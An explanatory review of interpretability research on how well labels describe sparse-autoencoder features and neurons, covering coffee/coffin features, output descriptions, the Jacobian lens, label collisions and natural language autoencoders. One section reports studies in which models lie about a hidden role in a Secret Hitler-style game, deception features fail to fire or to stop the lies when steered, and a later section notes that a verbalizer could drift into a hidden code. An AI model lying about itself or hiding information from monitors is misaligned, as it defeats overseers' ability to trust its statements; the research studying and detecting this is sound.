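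Some of the paraphrases also lose the reasoning they were meant to keep. In one original passage, the writer plans how to work out where ethical problems in AI arise. The paraphrase only states that the risks are greatest during data collection, so a feature for planning should not fire on it. Neither objection applies to feature 4010, because the paraphrase about marbles keeps the whole calculation and wiping a table involves no problem to solve.

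It is also unclear how many good features would pass. Gemini could make up to 50 attempts at each kind of counterexample, and Ma and colleagues do not report testing the procedure on features with an undisputed meaning. If most features for coffee or tennis also failed, the result of 0 out of 248 would be weaker evidence about reasoning.

Worked solutions to hard problems run far beyond 64 tokens, so cutting them to that length leaves mostly the openings, where phrases like "First, I need to" are common. A feature that fires when a model detects a mistake halfway through a solution would have had little chance of becoming a candidate.

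Another reply is that a cue can be part of the reasoning process. A language model reads its own earlier words, so writing "wait" may lead it to recheck a step. Ma and colleagues accept that wording can be a genuine part of how reasoning is expressed, and they cite studies in which steering such features made models reason at greater length. To find out whether a feature takes part in the reasoning, someone has to alter it and see what changes, but their main tests record only what makes it fire.

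Ma and colleagues ran a small steering experiment on three features of Gemma 3 12B, adding twice each feature's maximum activation. On 30 competition maths problems, accuracy fell from 27% to 20% with one feature and to 10% with another, and the third made no difference. On difficult science questions, the three features reduced accuracy from 38% to 14%, 20% and 33%. Ma and colleagues describe these results as minimal changes or degradations, but a fall from 38% to 14% is large. Two of the science scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among four answers, so the steering probably disrupted the model's output in general. Ablating the features would have been a better test of whether the model depends on them.

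The study gives good reason to distrust a "reasoning" label based on contrast alone. It doesn't rule out that SAEs contain information about reasoning, which Ma and colleagues say may be spread across many features.

### A coffee feature that fires on coffins

Labels for much simpler concepts can fail in the same way. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) used the open model Llama 3.1 8B, with public SAEs for all 32 layers, to repeat some of Anthropic's experiments.

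One feature in layer 18 matched its label, "mentions of coffee and related terms". It fired on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. When Ronge and colleagues raised its activation and asked the model to continue "My favorite drink is", the model wrote about coffee instead of cocktails.

A feature in layer 29 had the label "references to coffee", but it also fired on "coffin", because it responds to the token "coff". Ronge and colleagues checked this by steering. They gave the model the start of a sentence in which five people at a funeral lower something, and the model continued with "coffin". When they suppressed the feature, the model still referred to a coffin but avoided that word, using others such as "casket".

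They found other labels that were wrong in different ways:

| Label | What makes the feature fire |
|---|---|
| The word "Morocco" and related concepts | The letters "mor", including in "morsel" and "morals" |
| Exposure to hazards or influential experiences | The word "exposure", including in photography |
| Drinks, particularly wine and coffee | Words after "cup of" or "drank", including "poison", but not "coffee" on its own |
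| Climate change and its impacts | More than 96% of all tokens |

These examples show that a label can sound specific and still be wrong about inputs that any English speaker could think of. Ronge and colleagues picked the examples by hand, so we can't tell from them how common such errors are.

Ronge and colleagues argue that token features like "coff" undermine the aim of extracting human concepts, and that research should focus on predicting and controlling what models write. The first claim is too strong. "The token 'coff'" would be an accurate and understandable description of the feature, so the problem is the label. The layer 18 feature also shows that the same model represents coffee.

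### Deception features in a game that rewards lying

A deception feature is harder to test than a coffee feature, because someone has to get the model to lie and know that it has lied. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, did this with a game adapted from the board game Secret Hitler. The model plays the Fascist Leader and wins if the other players elect it president without discovering its role. It receives a prewritten transcript of the first five rounds and most of the sixth, in which two players demand to know whether it is a Liberal or a Fascist. The rules forbid lying, but nobody enforces them. The model then writes its speech, and it has lied if it claims to be a Liberal.

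DeLeeuw and colleagues tested 38 models, and all of them lied at least once. The researchers ran between 2 and 30 trials per model, too few for reliable comparisons, and lost some of the records when a hosting service closed. The game's prompt tells the model to play ruthlessly and care only about winning, so the game elicits lies but can't show how often models lie unprompted.

To see which features fired, they used Gemma 2 and the public Gemma Scope SAEs, and searched the automatic labels for words such as "deception" and "falsehood". Four of the features they found failed to fire in most of the examples where the model lied: "deception and betrayal", "falsehoods in political speech", "deception and manipulation" and "misinformation in news contexts". Only a feature labelled as secrecy in interactions fired reliably.

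DeLeeuw and colleagues give no firing rates for these features. In an appendix, they describe two of the four as "consistently flagged" but do not make clear whether this refers to the label search or to firing. The result is best treated as preliminary.

A plausible reason the features did not fire is that an explainer would label a feature "deception and betrayal" because it fires on passages about people deceiving each other. The sentence "I am a Liberal" does not describe deception, and an honest Liberal would say the same thing. A feature could distinguish the lie from the truth only by combining the statement with the role assigned much earlier in the prompt. The label may therefore be a fair description of what the feature responds to and still mislead a supervisor who relies on the feature to detect lies.

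Because the game is about hidden roles, the secrecy feature might fire just as much when the model plays an honest Liberal. Giving the model the same transcript with a different role would show whether it does. DeLeeuw and colleagues list further control conditions as future work.

They also tried to stop the lies by steering more than 100 hand-picked features in Llama 3.3 70B. For this they used a version of the game with snails and slugs in place of political parties. The model went on claiming to be a snail when they turned individual deception features down as far as the tool allowed. With the feature "tactical deception and misdirection methods", it lied at both the lowest and the highest setting. There were three exceptions:

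- Suppressing three features at once occasionally prevented the lie but left the model barely coherent.
- Raising a feature for linking words in formal declarations produced guilty confessions that read like public apologies.
- Raising a feature for people falling for deception could make the model lie in response to prompts where it otherwise didn't.

Suppressing a banana feature did stop the model from mentioning bananas, but that tests control over a topic. The equivalent for a deception feature would be to stop the model from writing about deception, and a model can lie without writing about deception. Llama may also have several features that support a lie, in which case suppressing one would leave the others in place. DeLeeuw and colleagues suggest that the features behind lying may be so closely tied to playing the game that removing them ruins both the lying and the play.

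### A bad label and a missing representation

Steering deception features in Llama 3.3 70B can change whether the model says it is conscious. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) told the model to focus on its own focusing and then asked whether it was conscious. They steered six features related to deception and roleplay, one of them labelled "Tactical deception and misdirection methods". When they suppressed any of the six, the model nearly always said yes, and when they amplified it, the model mostly said no.

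A feature with this label can therefore influence what the model says about itself, even though steering it didn't stop the lies in the game. That doesn't establish that the label is right. The experimenters know which answer in the game is false, but nobody knows the true answer to the question about consciousness, so a change from "no" to "yes" can't show whether the model became more honest.

The model may still have an internal record of lying even when the labelled features do not fire. *The Secret Agenda* supports this with a second experiment, in which Llama 70B responded to 149 prompts about insider trading. Without using labels, DeLeeuw and colleagues found that SAE activations differed between responses that carried out the trade and responses that refused. This is weak evidence about deception, because making an illegal trade is not the same as lying about it. The features that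 differed most had labels such as "Financial trading transactions" and "Securities market regulation", so they may reflect only the subject of the text.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compares how well classifiers detect several types of lie from Gemma 2 27B's raw activations and from its SAE features taken together. The SAE features did about as well as the raw activations or slightly worse on most datasets, so they retained most of the activations' information about deception. A probe in *AgentDecept* (2026) also detected falsification, with an AUROC of 0.979.

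In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) had language models play another game of hidden roles and found that two individual SAE features also detected deception well, although neither could be used to steer the model. Searching a dictionary for the word "deception" is therefore a poor way to find the features that matter, and a failed search is weak evidence about the rest of the dictionary. Researchers can instead look for features whose activations differ between known lies and honest answers. This again selects features by contrast, so they would need to check that the features respond to the lie and not to a phrase that happens to be common in the dataset's lies.

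## What makes a feature fire and what the feature does

Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that fires mainly on sentences about business and competition but makes the model more likely to write about war. The connection makes sense in hindsight, because English has phrases like "trade war", "bidding war" and "culture war". The label "business competition" could correctly describe what makes the feature fire and still mislead anyone who steers the feature to get more text about business.

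What makes a neuron or SAE feature fire can differ from what it does, because the two depend on different weights. Simulation, detection and fuzzing test only predictions about activations, so researchers have to measure effects separately.

### Measuring an effect

Ablation measures how much a model depends on a feature. The simplest version sets the feature's activation to zero, but zero may be an unusual value for it, and later layers may react to the unusual value as well as to the missing information. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) mainly uses mean ablation, which replaces an activation with its average over a dataset.

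They tested it on verbs that have to agree with their subjects. After "The athlete that the managers like", Llama 3.1 8B should prefer "does" to "do", so they measured the gap between the two words' scores. They then left a chosen set of neurons intact, ablated the rest, and calculated

faithfulness = (gap with only the chosen neurons − gap with all ablated) / (gap in the full model − gap with all ablated)

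If the gap is 4 in the full model, 0 with every neuron ablated and 3 with only the chosen neurons intact, faithfulness is 0.75. Keeping about 200 neurons intact, counting a neuron separately at each token, brought faithfulness close to 1.

Researchers learn little about what a feature contributes from ablation alone. Steering is more informative, because they can read what the model writes when they increase the feature's activation. To test a specific claim, such as that a neuron encodes the year, they can swap in an activation from another prompt, which is a value the feature takes naturally.

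The cheapest method doesn't run the model at all. The model's final table of weights has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and a token's score is the dot product of its row with the final vector. Researchers can multiply the same rows by a feature's output vector to see which tokens the feature promotes. Here is an invented example for the output vector (1, −1, 0.5):

| Token | Row in the final table | Dot product |
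|---|---|---|
| war | (2, 0, 1) | 2.5 |
| market | (1, 1, 0) | 0 |
| calm | (−1, 1, 0) | −2 |

This feature would promote "war" and suppress "calm". But the calculation assumes the vector already points in the direction it will have at the end of the model. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that only the last layers have to match the final table, and earlier layers may store a concept in whatever direction suits the next computation.

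### Information encoded and information used

A feature encodes a piece of information if its activation varies with that information. The model uses the information if changing the activation changes a behaviour that depends on the information. Huang and colleagues take this distinction from a 2022 paper by Antverg and Belinkov, and say it matters for model editing. If a neuron labelled "years" only encodes years, editing it will not change the model's output about years.

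They test for use with the activation swap on prompts of the form "The year after Y is". If the neuron carries the year, giving it the activation from a prompt about another year should change the answer to match that prompt. The model must answer every prompt correctly before the swap, so that the test measures the description and not the model's ability. The score is the share of prompt pairs in which the answer changes as predicted. Success on even one task is strong evidence that the neuron carries the year, but failure is weaker evidence that it doesn't, since the model might use the neuron in some other task.

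Huang and colleagues applied this test to OpenAI's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons. They grouped similar descriptions into a few concepts, including numbers, verbs and locations, which covered about 80,000 neurons. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, putting a verb into the past tense and naming a country's capital. For each concept, they ranked neurons by how well their descriptions had scored and swapped the activations of the top-ranked neurons together. They compared the results with those from swapping randomly chosen neurons and neurons whose activations correlated with the relevant words.

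Neurons chosen by their descriptions did about as well as random ones on most tasks. Neurons with descriptions about numbers did better than random, but far worse than neurons chosen by correlation. Huang and colleagues found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour in the predicted way.

The correlation method also chose neurons by when they fired, but it found ones that mattered. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons with the highest correlation accounted for 80% of the effect. The descriptions therefore failed partly because they were wrong about when the neurons fired, as the same researchers' precision and recall figures suggest. More accurate descriptions would probably have picked out more useful neurons, though the correlation method had the advantage of using activations on the test inputs.

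Knowing more about what makes a feature fire would not fully explain what the feature does. Huang and colleagues point out that, of two neurons labelled "numerical values", one in the first layer may detect a number while one in a middle layer may compare two numbers.

Neurons can still be worth studying even though single-neuron swaps failed. Arora and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct questions that required it to get from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. They found small sets of neurons that carried individual steps, such as city to state, and steering these sets changed the answer.

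### Describing features by their output

Gur-Arieh and colleagues produce output descriptions in two ways. The first, VocabProj, multiplies the feature's output vector by the model's final table, as in the "war" example, and lists the 50 most promoted and 50 most suppressed tokens. The second, TokenChange, runs the model on 32 random passages, holds the feature at a high activation and lists the tokens whose scores change most. Unlike VocabProj, it includes the feature's effects through later layers. In both cases, an explainer then looks for a theme in the list and writes a description.

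They compared these descriptions with ones based on the strongest activating passages, using more than 12,000 features from four models. Each description faced two tests:

- **Input test.** A language model reads the description and writes five sentences that should make the feature fire and five that shouldn't. The description passes if the feature's average peak activation is higher on the first five.
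- **Output test.** The researchers steer the feature while the model continues openings such as "I think", then do the same with two random features. A judge reads the description and chooses which of the three sets of texts it matches, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

The table gives the share of SAE features whose descriptions passed. The features come from the feed-forward blocks of Llama 3.1 8B and the running sum of GPT-2 small. Margins of error are between two and three percentage points.

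| Basis of the description | Llama, input | Llama, output | GPT-2, input | GPT-2, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest passages | 56% | 50% | 44% | 44% |
| VocabProj | 20% | 48% | 24% | 43% |
| TokenChange | 25% | 53% | 25% | 43% |
| All three kinds of data, one description | 63% | 52% | 60% | 47% |
| All three descriptions joined together | 39% | 56% | 42% | 47% |

Output descriptions did much worse on the input test. Scores can fall so far below 50% because an SAE feature that doesn't fire on any of the ten sentences counts as a failure.

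Their advantage on the output test was smaller and less consistent. It was clearest for features from the running sum of Gemma 2 2B, where VocabProj descriptions passed 57% of the time and TokenChange descriptions 55%, compared with 49% for passage-based descriptions. In the table above, most differences between single methods on the output test are within the margins of error.

The output test may understate the advantage. Half of the steered texts come from pushing the feature's activation down, which should make the feature's subject less common, but the judge must match the description to the whole set. Gur-Arieh and colleagues say the test is fairly noisy and that their methods do not distinguish promoted from suppressed concepts.

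Combining the two kinds of information helped on both tests. When the explainer had promoted tokens as well as passages, the input score for the Gemma features rose from about 57% to 67%, even though the promoted tokens come from weights that play no part in making the features fire. The tokens help because what makes a feature fire is often related to what it does. The topic may be easier to recognise from a list of promoted words than from five passages.

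To see how the two kinds of description relate, Gur-Arieh and colleagues read both for 100 features whose descriptions had passed both tests:

| Relation | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | 41% | Both concern genres of storytelling |
| Complementary | 23% | Fires on political events and milestones; promotes words for days, weeks and months |
| Output description more general | 23% | Promotes words related to birdwatching in general |
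| No clear relation | 13% | Fires on notable places and organisations; promotes words about self-reflection and purpose |

So even when a feature had good descriptions of both kinds, the trigger description alone often left something out. These percentages may not hold for features in general, because the selection excluded any feature with a description that failed a test.

Output descriptions can also help with dead features, which never fire on the text researchers have collected. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 dead features from Gemma 2 2B and built prompts from the words those features promoted. These prompts made 62% of the running-sum features fire, but only 9% of those from feed-forward blocks. One feature that promoted words about games and players fired on a phrase about player agency and branching narratives. However, most of the successes came from prompts containing only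 a start marker and one other token. Such a result shows that a feature can fire, but not that it has a role in ordinary text.

The output methods also take less computation than searching 25,000 passages for strong activations. For all the feed-forward features in Gemma 2 2B, VocabProj took about 140 times less and TokenChange about 390 times less. But both rely on words in the model's vocabulary, so they may not work for features such as one that tracks position in a text.

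### Scoring a description of an effect

Paulo and colleagues define an output feature as one that gives the model's output a property that is easy to describe in words. Their example is a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words associated with reputation. It fires where such words are likely to come next, which can happen in many kinds of passage, and its detection score was only 0.6. An explainer could describe those passages exactly only by working out what the model was about to predict, but it can describe the effect just from the words that the feature produces.

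They developed intervention scoring for such descriptions. The model continues a set of prompts twice, once normally and once with the feature steered. A judge then estimates how probable the description z is after reading each text:

score = average log p(z | steered text) − average log p(z | normal text)

If reading the steered text raises the probability of the description "words about reputation" from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50, the score is ln 20, or about 3. If the text doesn't make the description any more probable, the score is 0.

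A very strong intervention could get a high score by making the model repeat one word. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features at a fixed strength, which they measure by how far steering changes the probabilities of the next token. If p is a token's normal probability and q its probability under steering, the strength is the average over prompts of

Σ p log(p / q)

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is 0 when steering changes nothing. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the same measure to set the strengths in their output test.

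Descriptions of SAE features scored higher than descriptions of random features, and higher than descriptions assigned to features at random. Intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, so features whose triggers were hard to describe tended to have effects that were somewhat easier to describe. Many features that earlier methods would have left unexplained could be clearly described by their effects. A low fuzzing score is therefore weak evidence that a feature has no describable role.

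These results come from layer 32 of the model's 42. Features that directly promote particular words are probably more common there than in earlier layers, so the share of features that intervention scoring rescues may be lower elsewhere.

### The "John" neuron

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron whose triggers look unrelated until someone reads its output. Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct promotes "John" in one prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and another about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automatic description, which covers when it activates, doesn't mention John.

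That description comes from a 2024 pipeline by Choi and colleagues, which generates several descriptions of each neuron from its activating passages and keeps the one with the best simulation score. Descriptions from this pipeline scored highest on Gur-Arieh and colleagues' input test, passing for 90% of the Llama neurons, so a poor method alone doesn't explain the omission. A likely reason is that the neuron has to act before the model writes "John", so the tokens where it activates come before the name and may not include it.

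The neuron's arithmetic is slightly more complicated than that of the neurons described so far. Neurons in Llama have two sets of input weights:

activation = s(x · gate weights) × (x · second weights)

The function s returns almost zero for a strongly negative total and almost the total itself for a large positive one. It acts as a gate that determines whether the neuron responds. The second total determines the sign of the response, so the activation can be large and negative. The model then adds the activation multiplied by a fixed output vector w.

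The John neuron's activation is always negative when its gate is open, so the neuron adds a positive multiple of −w. The numbers in the table below are invented, and each unit of w lowers the score of "John" by 0.5.

| Step | Password cracker | Gospel author | Unrelated prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate total | 4 | 3 | −6 |
| Gate total after s | 3.9 | 2.9 | −0.01 |
| Second total | −2 | −2 | 1 |
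| Activation | −7.9 | −5.7 | −0.01 |
| Change in the score of "John" | +3.9 | +2.9 | about 0 |

"John" is among the tokens that w suppresses, but the neuron's activation is negative, so the neuron promotes "John". Someone who looked only at the tokens that w promotes would miss this effect.

The neuron's triggers appear to mix computer security with the Bible, but its output has the same effect in both prompts. Shone and Dunlap (2026) call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector" in a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. The context determines when the neuron acts and how strongly, but the neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector. They report that neurons' output vectors steer models about as well as trained methods do.

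### Reading output through the Jacobian lens

Shone and Dunlap read output vectors with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which takes account of what later layers do to a vector. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced it to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure of mathematics* (2026) sets out the calculation:

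1. Take the activation vector at one token of a text, after a given layer.
2. Calculate how a tiny change in each of its entries would change each entry of the final vector, at the same token or a later one. These rates of change form a table called the Jacobian.
3. Average the tables over many texts and pairs of tokens to get one table, J, for the layer.
4. Multiply the output vector w by J, then by the model's final table U, to get a score for each token.

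So the lens calculates UJw, while VocabProj calculates roughly Uw. Suppose w is (1, 0), the row for "tax" in U is (1, 0), and the row for "John" is (0, 1). VocabProj then shows that w promotes "tax". But if later layers move the value in the first entry to the second, Jw is (0, 1), and the lens correctly shows that w promotes "John".

The lens is approximate because it assumes that a vector's effect is proportional to its size, which holds only for small changes, and because it averages over contexts in which the later layers may behave differently. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, it also reads only single tokens, although many concepts need several. Its readings are noisy in early layers, and in late layers they show little beyond what the model is about to output. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, they were most informative between about 38% and 92% of the way through the model. The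 John neuron would fall inside that range if Llama is similar.

Some token positions also add a lot of noise to the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026, *Circuits Updates*) reduce this noise by calculating a separate Jacobian for each cluster of similar activations and largely discarding the clusters that give poor readings.

Using the J-lens, Shone and Dunlap estimate that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is compatible with the older finding that many neurons are polysemantic, because that finding was about what makes a neuron fire. A neuron can fire on many unrelated inputs and still add a single concept each time, as the John neuron does.

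The estimate counts only cases in which a neuron adds two concepts at the same time, so it doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have one meaning. It leaves out a neuron that promotes one concept when its activation is positive and another when it is negative. The figure also depends on the lens and on which concepts the researchers regard as unrelated.

Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. This makes it less likely that the readings are only a product of the lens.

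### When an intervention misleads

Steering can push a model into states it never enters on its own. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues strongly steered a feature described as purchasing activities, the model wrote "purchase" over and over. A judge could easily match this text to the description, but it is little evidence of how the feature works at normal activations. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore used weaker steering in their main test.

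Editing an SAE feature can cause a different problem, because an SAE doesn't rebuild the activation vector exactly. If researchers replace the true vector with the edited reconstruction, they also remove everything the SAE missed, which alone may change the output. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding the reconstruction error back, so that only the chosen feature changes, and comparing the result with edits of the same size that should have no effect.

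Even natural values can put a model in an unnatural state. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case from Makelov and colleagues in which an activation swap changed the answer through a route the model didn't ordinarily use. To see how this can happen, suppose a model has two numbers, p and q. The value of p depends on the prompt, but later layers don't use it. They do use q, but q is always 0.

| State | p | q | Effect on the answer |
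|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 1 | 0 | None |
| Second prompt | 0 | 0 | None |
| Second prompt after the swap | 0.5 | 0.5 | Answer changes |

The researchers swap the activation along a direction that combines p and q equally. Copying the value that occurs naturally in the first prompt into the second prompt sets both p and q to 0.5. The new value of q changes the answer, although q never varies in normal use. A researcher could wrongly conclude that the model uses the direction to carry the information in p.

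This problem is less serious for a single neuron, since its activation is one number that the model computes. But a natural value for one neuron can still be unusual in combination with the other neurons' activations.

An intervention can also fail to detect a feature that the model uses. If several features carry the same information, ablating one may not change the output because the others compensate. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. So even if ablating the John neuron didn't change the answer about the Gospel, the neuron might still contribute to that answer in the intact model.

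A clear effect on the output doesn't show what the model uses a feature for either. A feature that raises the score of "John" could help the model recall a fact, continue a familiar phrase or repeat a name from earlier in the text. A list of promoted tokens could also miss a feature's role entirely. For example, a neuron that helps count sentences might mainly influence later neurons rather than promote particular words.

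Lamsiyah and colleagues count it as moderate evidence for a feature's role if a targeted intervention has the predicted result. The evidence is stronger, in their view, if researchers also change the relevant meaning in the input, control for reconstruction errors and test whether the effect could have come through another pathway. A successful intervention may be enough for someone who only wants to control the output, but it doesn't fully explain how the model works without the intervention.

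Tigges and colleagues study the unedited model more directly by tracing which earlier neurons drive a neuron's activation and which later neurons use its output. They group these connections into modes, one for each function of the neuron, and treat the similarity of the activating texts as secondary. Most neurons in their Qwen model had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. For example, a neuron for Colorado also has a rare mode for tornadoes.

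## Describing many features at once, and identifying a state without explaining it

The Qwen neuron for Colorado may have one main function, but the label "Colorado" might fit other neurons in the same model equally well, so an accurate description of a feature may not be enough to identify it. A text can also identify an internal state without describing it accurately, which is easy to miss when the text is fluent English.

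### One label for 101 features

McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, counted how often features share a label among 722 SAE features from two language models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. Experts had labelled these features by hand for an earlier study.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Distinct labels | 235 |
| Features that share a label with at least one other | 593 (82.1%) |
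| Features that share a label with at least nine others | 291 (40.3%) |
| Features labelled "plural nouns" | 101 |

The experts' notes show differences among the 101 "plural nouns" features that the label omits. Some fire on plural nouns in algebra, some in scientific writing and some in several languages, and others predict words such as "are" and "were".

McCann also measures the sharing in bits. One bit of information halves the number of candidates, so it takes log₂ 722, or 9.50 bits, to pick out one of 722 features. If n features have the same label, a reader who knows the label still needs log₂ n bits to find the right one. Averaged over all 722 features, the missing information is

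Σ (n / 722) × log₂ n

where the sum runs over the labels. This comes to 2.85 bits, so the labels supply 6.65 of the 9.50 bits, or 70%. The remaining uncertainty is about the same as in a choice among seven equally likely features. "Plural nouns" alone accounts for a third of it, because 101/722 × log₂ 101 is 0.93 bits.

These figures may not hold for SAE features in general. The 15 most common labels, which cover 45% of the sample, all concern grammatical number or gender, so the sample contains unusually many similar features. But the sample is also tiny, and features with unique labels among 722 might share them with many others in a dictionary of millions. The paper's separate counts for the two models also add up to 747 rather than 722, though it mentions only one duplicate.

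McCann expects labels written by language models to overlap at least as much, but did not measure this. Exact matches may be rarer among them, because a model can word the same idea in many ways, but different wording doesn't help a reader if the meaning is the same.

The paper attributes the overlap partly to brevity, since 73% of the labels have three words or fewer. But length can't be the main limit, because ten thousand common words can form a trillion three-word strings. Even if only one in a thousand made sense, there would be a billion possible labels. A likelier reason is that people describe features with familiar categories, which are far fewer.

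### Telling a feature from its neighbours

A feature's detection score does not show whether other features have the same label. Suppose two features share a label and fire on the same test passages. The judge sees only the label and the passages, so it makes the same predictions for both features, and both get the same score, say 95%. Giving that label to a hundred more features would not change the score.

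Features with the same label rarely fire on exactly the same passages, so a detection test can expose some of the differences. If a "plural nouns" feature fires only in algebra, the label will get a low score, because random text is full of plural nouns. The test misses more of these differences when the subject is rarer. Suppose feature A fires when people drink coffee and feature B when people grow or trade it. The label "coffee" would get a high score for both, because few random passages mention coffee.

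McCann proposes a discrimination score to catch this. For each feature, the researcher finds its neighbours, the features that fire on the most similar sets of texts. For each neighbour, the researcher collects pairs of passages, one where only the original feature fires and one where only the neighbour fires. The judge reads the original feature's description and estimates the probability that the feature fires on each passage. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge gives the higher probability to the passage where the original feature fires, averaged over the neighbours.

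Here is an invented example for feature A, with B as its only neighbour. Each cell in the last two columns gives the judge's probability for A's passage, then for B's.

| Only A fires | Only B fires | Given "coffee" | Given "drinking coffee" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "She ordered a black coffee" | "Frost damaged the coffee trees" | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.1 |
| "He spilled his coffee" | "Coffee exports fell in June" | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.2 |
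| "The café served coffee until six" | "Farmers dry coffee in the sun" | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.3 |
| "Coffee keeps me awake" | "Buyers taste coffee before the auction" | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.7, 0.8 |

"Drinking coffee" puts three of the four pairs in the right order, so its score is 0.75. "Coffee" produces four ties. McCann says such a label should score about 0.5, but the printed formula gives ties no credit, so the score would be 0. Counting each tie as half a success gives the intended result.

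The neighbours' passages serve as hard negatives, like those Delisle and Tan used. With eight neighbours and four pairs for each, the test requires 64 judgements per feature. McCann estimates that this is roughly 32 times as much work as a detection score, but Paulo and colleagues' detection test used 200 passages per feature, so the real difference may be small.

The paper does not test the score on real features, and the result would depend on how the researcher chooses the neighbours. The score is also undefined for two features that fire on exactly the same texts, since no passage separates them. A researcher could not tell such features apart by describing their triggers, but might be able to by describing their effects.

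A simpler correction divides a label's detection score by the number of features that share that label. A score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" would become 0.95/101, or about 0.009. This is too crude to use as a target, because an explainer could avoid the penalty by rewording the label as "nouns in the plural".

### When a shared label is good enough

Many uses of a label don't require it to be unique. Every SAE feature has an identifying number, so researchers can say which one they mean. Someone who wants to stop a model from writing about coffee would want to find all the coffee features, and a shared label makes that easier. Some labels may also repeat because the model represents one concept in several places, a possibility McCann accepts. More than half of the repeated labels occur in more than one layer.

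A shared label becomes a problem when someone uses it to explain a particular behaviour. If a researcher reports that a model uses a "plural nouns" feature to choose between "is" and "are", a reader who has only the label can't tell which of the 101 features with that label is responsible. The reader also can't assume that the results of an experiment on one of them apply to the rest.

Making labels more specific doesn't necessarily solve this. Ronge and colleagues found five coffee features in a single SAE, each with a slightly different description. They chose a group of words to match each description and tested all five features on every group. Every feature fired on every group, and none fired clearly more on its own, so the descriptions did not distinguish the features.

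Larger dictionaries probably make such groups more common. Ronge and colleagues recount that one "San Francisco" feature in Anthropic's SAE with 1 million features corresponded to two in the 4-million version and eleven in the 34-million version. But explainers can be trained to write more distinctive descriptions. *SAEExplainer* compared the similarity of features' directions with the similarity of their descriptions for 2,000 features of Llama 3.1 8B. Its descriptions separated dissimilar features better than Neuronpedia's, which tended to be broader.

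The details that best identify something may describe it poorly. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) shows this with whole messages from conversations. A judge read a list of descriptions of the features active in a message and had to find that message among ten candidates. It succeeded 95% of the time when the list contained the features with the highest activation on any single token, because their descriptions referred to rare, specific words. But when the judge had to choose which list described a message more completely, it preferred features trained on the average of the whole message 80% of the time.

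### Turning an activation into text and back

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) produce texts that have to identify an internal state. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained them on three Claude models. An NLA consists of two language models, a verbalizer and a reconstructor, and works as follows:

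1. Run the target model on a text and take its activation vector at one token, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through.
2. Insert the vector into a fixed prompt for the verbalizer, a copy of the target model, in the place where a word's vector would normally go. The verbalizer writes four or five short snippets of text.
3. Give only these snippets to the reconstructor, a copy of the target model's layers up to the one that produced the vector. The reconstructor outputs a new vector.
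4. Measure the squared distance between the original vector h and the new vector ĥ.

Training adjusts the reconstructor directly to reduce this distance. It adjusts the verbalizer through reinforcement learning, which gives a higher reward to texts that lead to a smaller distance and so makes them more likely.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

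FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation vector. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always returned this average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The trained NLAs scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so the texts contain much but not all of the information needed to rebuild the vectors.

An NLA text describes a whole activation vector rather than a single feature. An SAE might split that vector into hundreds of active features, and the NLA text doesn't show which part of the vector led to which phrase. It also applies to one token in one text, whereas a feature's label is supposed to hold wherever the feature fires. We therefore can't use a detection score to check an NLA text.

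### Why the text is readable but need not be true

The training goal doesn't require the text to be in English, or even to have a meaning related to the activation. If training led the verbalizer to produce a code that only the reconstructor could decode, the distance would be just as small. In some early runs, the text did become garbled while the FVE continued to rise.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues keep the text readable in two ways. Before the main training, they have Claude Opus 4.5 read passages that break off partway and summarise what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. They train the verbalizer to write such summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. This preparation alone gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. During the main training, they penalise the verbalizer for writing too differently from how it did after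 this preparation.

The tests found no private code in the final NLAs. Paraphrasing the texts, shuffling the snippets or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, which would be surprising if the information lay in a hidden pattern of words. The verbalizer sometimes quotes whole sentences, but it can't simply copy out its input, because its text is limited to fewer than 500 tokens and the training passages can be longer.

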